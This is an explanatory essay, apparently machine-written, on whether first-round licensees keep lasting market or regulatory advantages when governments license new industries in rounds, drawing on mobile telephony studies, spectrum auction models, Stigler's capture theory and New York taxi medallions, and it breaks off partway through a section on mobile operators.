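# Do early licensees entrench themselves when new industries are licensed in rounds?

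## Licensing in rounds and how entrenchment is measured

In many industries, such as mobile telephony, broadcasting, casino gambling and legal cannabis growing, firms generally need a government licence to sell. When such an industry is new, governments often issue a few licences first and more some years later. The first licensees may gain only a temporary lead that competition erodes, or they may gain a lasting hold on the market or the rules that govern it.

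A licensing round is an occasion on which a government issues licences to operate in a given industry. First-round holders are firms licensed in the first round, as well as firms whose older, narrower licences the government converts into licences for the new market. Firms licensed in any later round are later entrants. The head start is the period when first-round holders may sell and later entrants may not.

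Entrenchment is an advantage that comes from holding an early licence and lasts after later rounds have opened the market. A firm that leads because it is better run is not entrenched, however long it leads, and neither is a firm whose lead disappears a year or two after newcomers arrive. First-round holders will almost certainly be bigger than newcomers when a later round opens, because they started earlier, so their size at that point is weak evidence of entrenchment.

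The question now applies to frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a US Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If some developers get approval well before others, they too will have a head start.

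### Why governments license in rounds

One reason is caution. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator who must decide when to approve a product without knowing how dangerous it is. The harm observed by time *t* is μ*t* + σ*z*(*t*), where μ is the true rate of harm, σ is the noisiness of the evidence and *z*(*t*) is a random term with mean zero and variance *t*. Because approval is hard to reverse, the regulator should wait until the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by at least the value of waiting for more evidence. This can be slow. It follows from the formula that the error in an estimate of μ shrinks with the square root of time, so halving the error takes four times as long.

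Carpenter had drugs in mind but intended the model to cover licences and permits too. Licensing in rounds differs because the evidence comes from the first firms' actual business. A government that is unsure whether casinos will bring crime can license a few and see whether crime rises, but those casinos gain customers in the meantime.

A more physical reason is scarcity, since two mobile networks cannot use the same radio frequencies in the same place without interfering with each other. *Early Mover Advantages* (Bijwaard, Janssen and Maasland, 2005) covers sixteen European countries, where each licence gave its owner the use of a band of spectrum and a firm could enter only when a government issued another licence.

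Staffing also limits the size of a round. An agency that has to vet every owner and inspect every site can process only so many applications a year, and a new agency can process fewer. Politics often keeps the first round small as well, because legislators who dislike gambling or cannabis may accept a small programme where they would vote down a large one.

A cap is the legal limit on the number of licences or on the size a licensee may reach. If a cap reflects a shortage of spectrum or inspectors, it should rise when the shortage ends. A cap that came out of a bargain has no such natural end, and the first-round licensees will take part in any renegotiation.

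### Four forms of staged licensing

In the simplest form of licensing in rounds, a government admits more firms to the same market. For example, a country with two mobile operators licenses a third, which must sell much the same service to the same population.

A government may instead convert a narrow licence into a broad one. In cannabis, the usual example, firms that grew for medical patients gain the right to supply all adults before newcomers get their licences. Counting the head start only from the first day of adult sales understates it, because the converted firms already have buildings, trained staff and a record with the regulator. Grandfathering is the general name for rules that let existing holders keep or convert their rights on easier terms than newcomers face.

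A later round may instead open a new territory. When a state that has licensed casinos in one region opens another, the later entrant may hardly compete with the first-round holder. That depends on how far gamblers will drive and whether the existing casino companies may also apply for the new region.

Governments also hold rounds for new bands or technologies. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) studies mobile operators in nineteen European markets. Some of the new firms entered with the licensing of third-generation networks, and existing operators also adopted the technology. Such a round can therefore both let newcomers in and enlarge the incumbents' holdings, unless the government uses a set-aside, which reserves some licences or spectrum for newcomers.

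In all four forms, the head start may be better measured in customers than in months. Bijwaard and colleagues attribute most of the early advantage they find to the penetration rate, the percentage of people who already had a mobile phone when a firm entered. A two-year head start leaves later entrants nearly the whole market if 2% of the population signs up in that time, but much less if 40% does. The earliest possible later round is not necessarily the best for newcomers, however. In *First mover advantages in mobile telecommunications*, Muck and Heimeshoff found that the long-run market share of 90 later entrants in 33 OECD countries first rose and then fell with penetration at the time of entry, which suggests that there is a best moment to issue additional licences.

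### Entrenchment in the market: share and profit

Market share is the usual measure of entrenchment, mainly because the figures are available. The raw percentage needs a comparison, and the natural one is an equal split among the firms. A firm with 40% of a four-firm market has 1.6 times an equal share (25%). In a two-firm market, the same 40% is only 0.8 times an equal share, and the firm is the smaller of the two.

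The ratio rises when a new firm is licensed, even before that firm sells anything. Suppose the leader holds 40% of a three-firm market, or 1.2 times an equal share. If the government licenses a fourth firm, the leader's ratio jumps to 1.6 although its sales have not changed. The ratio should therefore be interpreted only after newcomers have had some time in the market. In the European mobile data, Bijwaard and colleagues found that entrants' shares grew fastest just after launch and flattened out after roughly 40 months. This period will differ in other industries.

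A cumulative share of sales also overstates first-round holders' current position, because they have been selling longer. Suppose they sell alone for three years in a market of 100 tonnes a year, and newcomers then take half the sales in years four and five. First-round holders have sold 80% of all the tonnes to date, but only half of the current year's. *Illinois Methodology*, which explains the figures on a dashboard of the state's cannabis testing records, gives this bias as the reason for comparing early and later licence classes quarter by quarter.

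In a growing market, one can also look only at new customers. Bijwaard and colleagues expressed an entrant's customers as a percentage of the whole population and related that number to the growth in penetration, which gives the share of new phone users who chose the entrant. Say penetration rises from 60% to 80% after a third operator arrives, and the newcomer signs up a quarter of the new users. It then serves only 5 of every 80 customers, about 6%, but it is winning new customers at three-quarters of the rate that an equal split among three firms would give it. If that continues, and if old customers can be persuaded to move, the incumbents' lead mostly reflects their head start.

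Profit is closer than market share to what a licence is worth, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions about entrenchment. Gomez and colleagues tracked both share and profit margin, measured as earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation divided by sales. They estimated that about 93% of a firm's share carried over from one period to the next, against 72% of its margin. At those rates, a one-off gain in share takes more than nine periods to halve, and a one-off gain in margin takes about two. A study of share alone will therefore tend to find longer-lasting advantages than a study of profit.

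Margins are also an imperfect measure of entrenchment. The measure that Gomez and colleagues use leaves out the cost of the licence, so a newcomer that paid heavily at auction can have the same margin as an incumbent that paid little but be a much worse investment. A cap on licences may also raise every firm's margin, since later entrants can earn licence rent too. Licence rent is the profit above the ordinary return that a firm earns because licences are scarce. High profits across a capped industry are therefore evidence of scarcity, but showing entrenchment requires a persistent gap between early and late licensees.

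### Concentration, and what the index leaves out

Economists often measure concentration across a whole market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in it. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

| Firm | Market share | Multiple of an equal share | Share squared |
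| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| B | 30% | 1.2 | 900 |
| C | 20% | 0.8 | 400 |
| D | 10% | 0.4 | 100 |
| Whole market | 100% | | 3,000 |

The 2023 US Merger Guidelines class a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to its staff, confirmed that the guidelines still apply. So 3,000 is high. But four equal firms would already score 2,500, and it takes six to get below 1,800. In the example, the government's decision to issue four licences accounts for 2,500 points and the inequality among the firms for the other 500. The HHI also doesn't show the order in which firms were licensed. If firm D had received the first licence and firm A the last, the HHI would still be 3,000, but there would be no entrenchment.

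A low HHI can be as misleading as a high one. The Illinois cannabis dashboard reports an HHI of 831, about what twelve equal firms would produce, which counts as competitive by the usual standard. *Illinois Methodology* does not lead with this number because the state caps both the number of cultivation licences and the growing area of the smaller, later class of growers. The HHI measures how sales divide among existing firms, so it leaves out would-be growers who could not get a licence and output that the size cap prevents. A market open to anybody can therefore have the same HHI as one that has turned away a hundred qualified applicants.

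### Entrenchment over the rules

First-round holders can also gain from the regulations themselves, for example if a cap stays low, a later round is repeatedly delayed, or newcomers struggle to meet the eligibility conditions.

Caps, delays and eligibility rules need different measures from market share and profit. For a cap, one can compare the number of licences with the number of qualified applicants, and check whether the limit changed when the original reason for it went away. For delay, one can count the months between the legal date for a later round and the first sale by a later entrant. The licence date is a poor substitute, since a new grower can take years to build its facility. For eligibility, one can estimate the proportion of would-be applicants that a condition excludes. A requirement of previous experience in the industry is the extreme case if only first-round licensees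 have been allowed to operate in it.

None of these measures shows why the rules came out as they did. The common accusation is regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for it. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that a rule benefits the industry is not enough. They also treat capture as a matter of degree: it is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime.

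Firms rarely write down their intentions, so this standard may seem too strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases. The argument for it is that neutral regulators can also favour early firms. In Carpenter's 2004 model, no firm has any political influence, yet early entrants to a market niche still get faster approval than later ones, even when the later products are better. Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested this on 1,080 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration eventually approved. Approval took longer the later a drug came in the order of entry, by 3.6 months for each standard deviation in the logarithm of that order. The pattern depended much more on the characteristics of the disease than on those of the company, which suggests pressure from patients rather than capture by producers. Delays for later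 entrants therefore give earlier firms a real advantage whatever the cause, but separate evidence is needed to show that those firms arranged the delays.

### Three explanations for the same gap

If the first-round licensee in a four-firm market still has its 40% share five years after a later round, at least three things could explain it.

The first explanation is that the firm had a head start, signing up customers while nobody else could, and those customers stayed. If that is right, the gap should be wider where the head start was longer or where more of the eventual customers signed up during it, and it should appear even among similar firms with identical licences.

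The terms of a licence may matter more than its date. First-round licences often allow more spectrum, more floor space or a larger growing area. If the leading firm's licence gives it 40% of the industry's permitted capacity, and it makes 40% of sales, then its capacity accounts for its share without any added effect from being early. Dividing a firm's share of sales by its share of permitted capacity is a rough check, because first-round holders may have helped write the tighter terms of later licences, which would itself be a form of entrenchment.

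Early licensees may also do well because they were stronger firms to begin with, a problem known as selection. It is serious in most industries, since able firms may choose to enter early. Bijwaard and colleagues argue that licensing largely removes the problem, because the government decides when entry is possible. That seems right about timing, but it leaves open which firms get the licences. In most of the countries they studied, the existing operator was a state telephone monopoly or its successor, with money and a known name before it sold its first mobile subscription. Gomez and colleagues control for fixed differences between firms, which helps. But a firm's place in the order of entry is also fixed, so it is hard to remove all the permanent differences between firms without also removing some of the effect of entry order. Cases in which a government drew the licensees by lot avoid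 the problem best, because chance then decides which firms go first.

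## Three views of what a first-round licence is worth

Scholars of early entry disagree about whether a 40% share like the one above is likely to last. Some expect early licences to entrench their holders, who can lock in customers, outbid challengers and lobby against further rounds. Others expect early advantages to fade as the market grows and technology changes. A third group thinks the outcome depends mostly on how the licences are designed: how many the government issues, how long the head start lasts, what later licences allow and whether holders may sell. Some of the economists below give arguments for more than one of these views.

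### Entrenchment through politics

The best-known political argument for a lasting advantage is that industries come to shape their own regulation. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that regulators then run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He began with American import quotas on oil, which raised its cost by about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler argued that existing refiners did not seek the cash because they would have had to share it with every firm that then entered refining.

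He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and cited airlines, banking and trucking as examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Federal control over deposit insurance had cut the entry of new banks by 60 percent. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

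In Stigler's account, voters put up with this because each policy costs them too little to be worth studying. The oil quotas, for example, cost each American roughly $25 a year. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gains ten organised opponents, and can't build a winning coalition from voters who only mildly object to each favour.

Licensing in rounds fits this argument well. When a legislature debates a second round, the first-round holders already have revenue, staff and lobbyists, while the firms that would gain from it have no licensed business yet, and most don't know whether they would win a licence. Stigler also conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign, and a first round of five licences creates a very concentrated industry.

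He did not think industries get everything they want, though. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, against 3.8% for the largest. A dominant first-round holder might likewise find legislators favouring its smaller rivals. His statistical evidence was also weaker than his thesis. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. All the statistically significant results supported this, but more than half of the results were not significant. According to ProMarket (2021), economists soon replaced the strong version of the theory, in which regulation only maximises the industry's profits, with one in which various interests compete and negotiate. The surviving claim is that the industry will always be heard, while other interests must organise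 first.

### Entrenchment through customers, costs and sites

A first-round holder may also keep its lead without any political influence. Bijwaard and colleagues consider switching costs the most important reason on the demand side. A customer may have spent effort getting used to a service, or may have signed a contract that is expensive to leave. For years, mobile customers who changed operator also lost their phone number. Firms that are present when people make their first choice have an advantage, because a later entrant must offer a much better deal to win them over.

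Costs can work in the same direction. Suppose running a mobile network costs 100 million a year, however many people use it. An operator with 4 million customers pays 25 per customer, and one with 1 million pays 100. The larger operator can set a price that the smaller one can't match, and so grows larger still. Some operators also charged less for calls within their own network, so new customers had a reason to choose the one their friends already used.

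A first-round licence may also be valuable because it lets a firm secure scarce assets, such as good locations, before its rivals. Gomez and colleagues describe a widely used 1988 classification by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, which attributes first-mover advantages to technological leadership, early control of scarce assets, and buyers' switching costs and uncertainty. An early licensee might take the casino site closest to a large city or one of the few shopfronts where zoning rules permit a cannabis shop, and rivals can't copy a location the way they can copy a good product.

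Research on early entry in general supports this view fairly well. Gomez and colleagues cite a 1997 review in which 54 of 66 tests supported first-mover advantages. But most of this research concerns ordinary markets, where firms choose when to enter, and the review found the advantage more often in studies that measured market share.

### Entrenchment by buying the next licence

In later rounds, an incumbent can also buy the new licences itself. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out the logic for patents in 1982, asking whether a monopolist or a would-be rival would pay more for the patent on a new product. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) restates the answer, which is that the monopolist will pay more if entry would push the industry's total profit below what a single firm could earn. The monopolist may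 want the patent even if it never uses it.

The same reasoning applies to a second licence. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 over the life of the licence if it is alone, and each firm earns 35 if a rival enters. The rival will pay up to 35, which is all it can earn. The incumbent would lose 65 if the rival entered, so it will pay up to that much to keep the rival out. In open bidding it wins at just over 35 and has almost 65 left, compared with 35 if it had let the rival in. The bids don't reflect what customers would gain from a second firm.

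Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, work through a version for radio spectrum, in which an extra licence also brings extra business. An incumbent holds *M* licences. Each licence earns π(1) under monopoly and π(2) with two firms in the market. The incumbent will then pay up to

π(2) + (*M* + 1) × [π(1) − π(2)]

for one more licence, while a newcomer will pay only π(2). The difference grows with *M*, so an incumbent that got more out of the first round has more reason to bid in the second. Newcomers may see this coming. If taking part in the auction costs them even a little, they will stay away and the incumbent will get the licence cheaply.

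If a government awards licences on merit instead of selling them, the incumbent can't buy the second one. It still has up to 65 at stake, so it could justify spending up to that much on lobbying or lawsuits against the round, while the rival could justify spending only up to 35 to support it.

Pre-emption gets harder when there are many licences to buy. Rodriguez (1997), in *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure*, studies a government that auctions *t* further licences one after another to firms that know the whole schedule. Let π(*m*) be each firm's profit when *m* firms are in the market. Buying every licence costs the incumbent π(2) + π(3) + … + π(*t* + 1). If it lets the newcomers in, they will fill all *t* places and it will earn π(*t* + 1). So it should pre-empt only if

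π(1) − [π(2) + π(3) + … + π(*t* + 1)] > π(*t* + 1).

With one licence, this reduces to π(1) > 2π(2), or 100 > 70 in the example above. With more licences, the condition depends on how quickly each firm's profit falls as others enter. Rodriguez's simplest case has linear demand, where each extra unit sold lowers the price by the same amount. A firm that earns 100 alone then earns about 44 with one rival, 25 with two and 16 with three.

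| Further licences | Cost of buying them all | Incumbent's profit after buying | Incumbent's profit if newcomers enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44 | 56 | 44 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 25 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 16 |

The incumbent buys out two further licences but gives up at three. Once a newcomer has entered, the existing firms have less reason to keep blocking others. With two firms earning 44 each, a third would reduce each one's profit by 19 but earn 25 itself, so it can outbid either one. Rodriguez finds that newcomers enter at every stage if the market starts with more than one incumbent, as long as profits don't fall too steeply as firms enter. If they do, the result can reverse. In the extreme case, where two firms would compete the price down to cost, newcomers expect to earn nothing and bid nothing, so a monopolist can keep every licence however many the government sells.

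An incumbent can also lose to a newcomer that offers something different. Suppose the two services differ enough for each firm to earn 55, and the incumbent would run the second service badly. The newcomer will pay up to 55 to get in, but the incumbent will pay at most 45 to keep it out. Gilbert and Newbery assume that the monopolist could make the new product as cheaply as a rival. Delbono and Lambertini drop that assumption and find that the newcomer can win.

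### Tullock's trap

A first-round holder that sells its licence receives the advantage through the sale price. If a licence earns 1 million a year above the ordinary return, and investors expect 10% a year on such assets, it will sell for about 10 million, because 10% of 10 million is 1 million. The seller receives the whole value of the licence rent, and the buyer earns an ordinary return on what it paid.

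Suppose the government plans a second round that would halve the rent. The licence falls in value to 5 million, and the buyer loses 5 million although it never made an unusual profit. It will fight the second round as hard as the original holder would have. Tullock (1975) called this the transitional gains trap. Moorhouse (1984), in *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?*, quotes him as saying that the successors "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift".

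New York's taxis are the standard example. The city required a licence, or medallion, for each cab, and Schaller Consulting's *Villain or Bogeyman* reports that it issued no new ones for more than half a century, with the total fixed at 11,787. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman 2017) reports that when the city auctioned 168 more in February 2014, the minimum bid was $650,000 and one medallion sold for a record $965,000. Many owners were drivers who had borrowed to buy in. *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (Kay 2004) argued that the city could no longer deregulate, because that would wipe out owners' savings. Phasing the system out would not help much either, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value.

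Tullock's argument supports the entrenchment view's claim about the rules but undercuts its claim about profit. A study of current owners' returns on investment would find nothing unusual and might lead a reader to conclude that the licences gave no advantage, because the evidence of the advantage is in the price of the licence. It is also unclear who counts as entrenched, since the firms that oppose the next round may not be the ones the government licensed first.

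Kay thought that the harm from restrictive licensing was irreversible, but in New York technology reversed it when the city could not. *Distressed Drivers* tells of a driver who borrowed $385,000 for a taxi medallion and earned a good living until the ride-hailing app Uber came to the city in the early 2010s. Medallion prices reached their record in 2014, after Uber's arrival, so even people putting their savings into these licences didn't see how exposed they were.

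### The case that early advantages fade

Most studies find that pioneers have larger market shares than later entrants. The marketing scholars Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis challenged this finding in 1993, partly because many studies looked only at surviving pioneers. If ten markets have one pioneer each, and five pioneers go out of business while the other five each hold 30% of their markets, a survey of existing firms would give an average share of 30%. Counting the failures as zero would give 15%. Bijwaard and colleagues also cite Golder and Tellis on this selection problem.

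Survivorship bias should be less of a problem with licences, because the government keeps a list of everyone who received one, and researchers can trace the failures if that list is public. But a struggling licensee often has a valuable licence to sell, so it may disappear through a sale instead of a bankruptcy. A study that follows company names will then count it as a failure even though its licence is still in use.

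Later entrants also have advantages. Bijwaard and colleagues mention that latecomers can learn from pioneers' mistakes, free-ride on their investment and advertising, and wait until there is less uncertainty about demand and technology. The first legal casino in a state has to persuade banks, neighbours and customers that casinos are respectable, and the second has much less persuading to do. In a licensed industry the regulator learns too, so later applicants may face clearer rules.

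Growth helps newcomers because they can expand without taking anybody's customers. Suppose a monopolist has 2 million customers when a rival arrives, and the market then grows to 6 million. If the two firms split the new customers equally, the rival ends up with 2 million, a third of the market, even if nobody switches. The incumbent also faces what Gomez and colleagues describe as a choice between harvesting and investing. It can keep prices high for the customers it has locked in, or cut them to compete for new ones. The faster the market grows, the more the incumbent gives up by harvesting.

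A change of technology can hurt early firms more directly. Gomez and colleagues review research suggesting that established firms tend to look for improvements close to what they already do, and that a new technology can make their experience obsolete. Their estimates for European mobile operators, discussed in the next section, also suggest this.

An early advantage that fades may still have been real. Bijwaard and colleagues cite two 1994 studies of frequently purchased consumer goods, which found that a longer lead gave the pioneer a bigger advantage and that competition then reduced it. Lieberman and Montgomery returned to the subject in 2013 and concluded that first-mover advantages often exist but are not inevitable.

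The fading view is weakened by the fact that most of its evidence comes from markets without a cap. If anybody may enter, the pioneer has to withstand the best challengers, including some that arrive decades later with a better idea. In a licensed market it faces only the firms that the government picked, and if those are mediocre, no stronger firm can take their place until the next round. So the fading view seems most plausible for industries where later rounds are large and frequent, or where a substitute needs no licence, as with Uber.

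### The case that the design decides

On the design view, the same firms would end up with quite different shares under different rules. Cramton and colleagues, one of whom worked at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), think the most important thing a government can do for competition in mobile services is to release more spectrum, and sooner.

Selling more licences in a round doesn't always bring in more newcomers. Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2004), in *License Auctions and Market Structure*, consider several incumbents that all want to keep a newcomer out but would each prefer that another paid to do it. Suppose two incumbents earn 50 each, and all three firms would earn 20 if a newcomer entered. The newcomer will bid 20 for a licence. Blocking it is worth 30 to each incumbent, but the one that pays is left with 30 while the other keeps 50. If they can't agree on who pays,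 the paper's formula implies that each incumbent bids half of the time and the newcomer gets in a quarter of the time. If the government sells two licences instead, each incumbent can buy one for 20 and keep 30, which beats the 20 it would earn if a newcomer took its place. Neither incumbent can free-ride on the other, so no newcomer enters.

European auctions of third-generation mobile licences came out roughly as this reasoning suggests. The Netherlands had five incumbents and sold five licences, all to the incumbents. Britain had four incumbents, sold five licences and reserved the largest for a newcomer, so one newcomer entered. Germany, also with four, let the bidding decide whether there would be four, five or six licensees. Two newcomers won licences, but only after the incumbents had kept bidding to squeeze them out, which added DM 35 billion to the DM 63 billion already bid. Hoppe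 and colleagues thought it almost certain that the two entrants had too little money left to build their networks, so winning a licence may not be enough to make a newcomer a competitor.

Sealed bids can also give newcomers a better chance than open bidding in the model of *Non-cooperative entry deterrence in license auctions* (2010), because open bidding lets incumbents see who is about to win, which helps them coordinate. In *Allocating essential inputs* (2024), Rey and Salant compare an incumbent with an entrant that has less spectrum or none. They find that the best allocation evens out the two firms' holdings if the government doesn't care about revenue, and that selling the licences either in sequence or all at once leaves the market too concentrated.

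Seeking revenue can lead a government to keep a monopoly when it should let in competitors. In Rodriguez's linear example, selling two licences to the incumbent raises 69 and leaves its monopoly in place. Selling three brings in three newcomers, but they pay only 16 each, or 48 in total. Cramton and colleagues show that revenue and competition do not always conflict. With one licence for sale and several possible entrants, banning the incumbent from bidding can raise as much as letting it bid, because the newcomers push the price up to 35 among themselves.

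The timing of the rounds also affects whether pre-emption is profitable. Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, finds that the usual argument for lasting monopoly fails when many units of capacity arrive in sequence, because keeping a rival out today changes the cost of doing so tomorrow. Whether the monopoly lasts depends on when capacity arrives and how much of it arrives early.

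The simplest way for a licensing scheme to fix market shares is to limit later licences. Suppose ten first-round growers may each use 100,000 square feet and forty later entrants may each use 5,000. The later entrants are four-fifths of the firms but have only a sixth of the permitted space. Even if they were better growers in every respect, they would still have a small share ten years later.

Whether holders can sell their licences may matter as much as any of this. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that their result assumes, without saying so, that nobody can transfer a patent afterwards. If firms can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, but this may not help competition. In the earlier example, a newcomer with the second licence earns 35 from it, while the incumbent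 would pay up to 65 to remove the newcomer, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. A set-aside therefore achieves little if the winner may sell to the incumbent a year later, unless competition authorities step in. The FCC allowed each bidder for satellite radio to win only one of the two licences on offer, as Cramton and colleagues note, and later let the two licensees merge.

There are two good objections to the design view. Cramton and colleagues themselves point out that keeping incumbents out may give licences to firms with higher costs and worse services, and that some concentration of spectrum may be efficient. The second objection is that first-round holders may have helped to write the terms, in which case the design is not an independent cause. Stigler thought it futile to preach to regulators about this, and said that only a change in their political support would change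 what they do. Whether later rounds can be designed to undo a head start (the subject of a later section) depends partly on who designs them.

### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations in three situations.

| Situation | Early licences entrench | Early advantages fade | The design decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several years after the second round | First-round holders stay well above an equal share, even if all licences have the same terms | Shares drift towards those of equally able firms | Shares follow the terms of the licences and move when the terms change |
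| After a change of technology | First-round holders buy the new licences or get the newcomers restricted | First-round holders lose ground | The result depends on who may hold the new licences |
| A lottery chose the licensees | First-round winners stay ahead of later winners | The gap between them closes | Winners with the same terms do about equally well, and any who may sell often do |

If early licences entrench their holders, the firm with 40% of a four-firm market should still have close to 40% many years after the second round. If early advantages fade, its share should drift towards 25%, unless it is a better firm. On the design view, its market share should be close to its share of the permitted capacity, and should fall if the government relaxes the limits on the other firms. A long-lasting gap in a single market fits more than one of these views, so it helps to compare countries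 or states that started with similar firms and chose different terms, or to watch what happens when one government changes its terms.

Stigler's work on trucks gives a good idea of what entrenchment against a new technology would look like. By 1930 trucks carried about 4% of freight between American cities and were quickly winning the shorter hauls from the railroads. States limited the weight of trucks, and some of the limits plainly show the railroads' influence. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer and the railroads had less to fear, and where the roads were better, so farmers had some influence as well as the railroads.

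The same history also supports the fading view, since trucking grew greatly anyway. Truckers then gained entry controls of their own, and their industry is the one that had 5,000 applications a year while the number of carriers fell. An early advantage can evidently fade for firms using one technology and reappear for the firms that replace them.

Lotteries should separate the views best because they avoid the selection problem, but different comparisons measure different things. Comparing winners with losers shows what a licence is worth, including any licence rent. Measuring the value of being early requires comparing first-round winners with people who won the same kind of licence in a later round. If the early winners are still ahead many years later, the head start must be the cause.

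Resale also complicates this, because a study that follows the lottery winners can reach a different conclusion from one that follows the licences. A winner with no experience may sell within months to a national company, and the business operating under the licence may dominate its market long after the winner has left. On Tullock's account, the winner's gain is the sale price, and the buyer will look no more profitable than any other business.

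## Do first licensees keep their market share? Mobile telephone networks

Mobile telephony is the best test of these predictions, because dozens of countries licensed operators one after another to sell similar services using similar technology. In 1990 most Western European countries had one telephone company, usually a state monopoly, and at most one mobile operator. France and Britain already had two mobile operators, and Greece had none. By 2004 governments in the sixteen countries that Bijwaard and colleagues studied had let in 42 later entrants.

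Researchers agree that first-round licensees, which this literature calls pioneers, had larger market shares than later entrants for years, but they disagree about how fast the gap shrank. It is also unclear how much of the gap came from the early licence, since many pioneers were the old monopolies.

### What a later entrant could expect

Bijwaard and colleagues had monthly figures from 1998 to September 2004 and yearly figures back to 1990. They began with people buying their first mobile phone. A typical entrant won only 4% of the new users who joined in its first month, 18% of those who joined in its first year, and 27% of those who joined in its first 30 months. Entrants started slowly partly because a nationwide network takes time to build, and service is worse until then.

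But 27% is about the 25% that each of four firms would get in an equal split. So within two or three years entrants were competing for new customers on fairly equal terms, and much of the incumbents' lead came from customers they already had.

To estimate where an entrant's share would settle, they fitted a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. An entrant's share *t* months after launch is

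share(*t*) = γ × (1 − e^(−β*t*))

where γ is the long-run share and β is the speed at which the firm approaches it. The long-run share depends on conditions on the day of entry:

γ = e^(*c* − 0.307*p* − 2.351*p*² + 1.333*H*)

Here *p* is the penetration rate as a fraction, *H* is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1 (so 0.4 means 4,000 on the usual scale), and *c* is a country-specific constant that averages about −2.1.

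If a fourth operator enters an average country where *H* is 0.4 and 10% of people have a phone, the exponent is −2.1 − 0.031 − 0.024 + 0.533, or about −1.62, and the operator's long-run share is 19.8%. If 60% have a phone, the exponent is −2.60 and the share is 7.4%. The speed β is 0.027 − 0.004*H* plus 0.178 times the rise in penetration since entry. If penetration rises by 20 percentage points in two years, β is 0.061 and the operator gets 77% of the way to its long-run share in that time.

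| People with a phone at entry | Long-run share | Multiple of an equal share (25%) | Share after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19.8% | 0.8 | 15.2% |
| 30% | 15.4% | 0.6 | 11.8% |
| 60% | 7.4% | 0.3 | 5.7% |

Later entry reduces a firm's long-run share, slightly at first and then steeply. Entering at 20% instead of 10% lowers it by less than two points, because the squared term is tiny when *p* is small. But even the entrant at 10% ends up with less than an equal share.

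Entrants also seem to win a larger share in more concentrated markets, but mostly because the market is split among fewer firms. With 30% penetration, an entrant can expect 34% of the market if it faces a monopolist and 15.4% if it faces three firms. The first figure is 0.7 times an equal share in a two-firm market, and the second is 0.6 times an equal share in a four-firm market.

An entrant's market share varies almost as much by country as by date of entry. At 30% penetration and equal concentration, an entrant would reach a share of about 21% in a country like Austria, Ireland or Portugal and about 9% in one like Sweden. Bijwaard and colleagues suspect that the difference reflects how well national regulators protected newcomers, which would support the design view. But they did not measure regulation, and the country constant also captures anything else peculiar to a country, including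 prices, on which they had no data.

The equation is also flawed as a way to forecast a whole market, because it fixes each entrant's long-run share on the day of entry and never lowers it when another firm arrives. The paper describes a market with four entrants, arriving at penetration rates of 5%, 22%, 40% and 53%. In an average country, the equation gives these firms long-run shares of about 45%, 22%, 12% and 8%, which leaves only 12% for the pioneer. That isn't plausible, so the equation is better for comparing entrants with each other than for predicting how much of the market a first-round licensee will keep.

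Muck and Heimeshoff fitted a similar growth model to monthly data on their 90 later entrants. They too found that entrants ended up larger where the market was more concentrated when they arrived, and smaller where there were more operators at entry or later. Entrants also approached their long-run share more slowly when the market currently had more operators or was more concentrated.

Muck and Heimeshoff found that an operator can be licensed too early as well as too late, but in Bijwaard and colleagues' sixteen-country data the estimated long-run share only falls as penetration rises. Muck and Heimeshoff also found that growth in penetration after entry slowed an entrant's progress, while Bijwaard and colleagues found that it helped. Muck and Heimeshoff took their result as strong evidence of first-mover advantage, presumably because it means that the established operators were winning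 most of the new customers. If so, market growth doesn't help newcomers as reliably as the fading view assumes.

### How fast the lead shrank

Sung (2014), in *Declining first-mover advantage in mobile telecommunications markets*, followed operators in 27 OECD countries from 1998 to 2009. Operators that had been in the market longer than their rivals had clearly higher market shares and profit margins. But this advantage declined as competition continued, especially in the second half of the 2000s.

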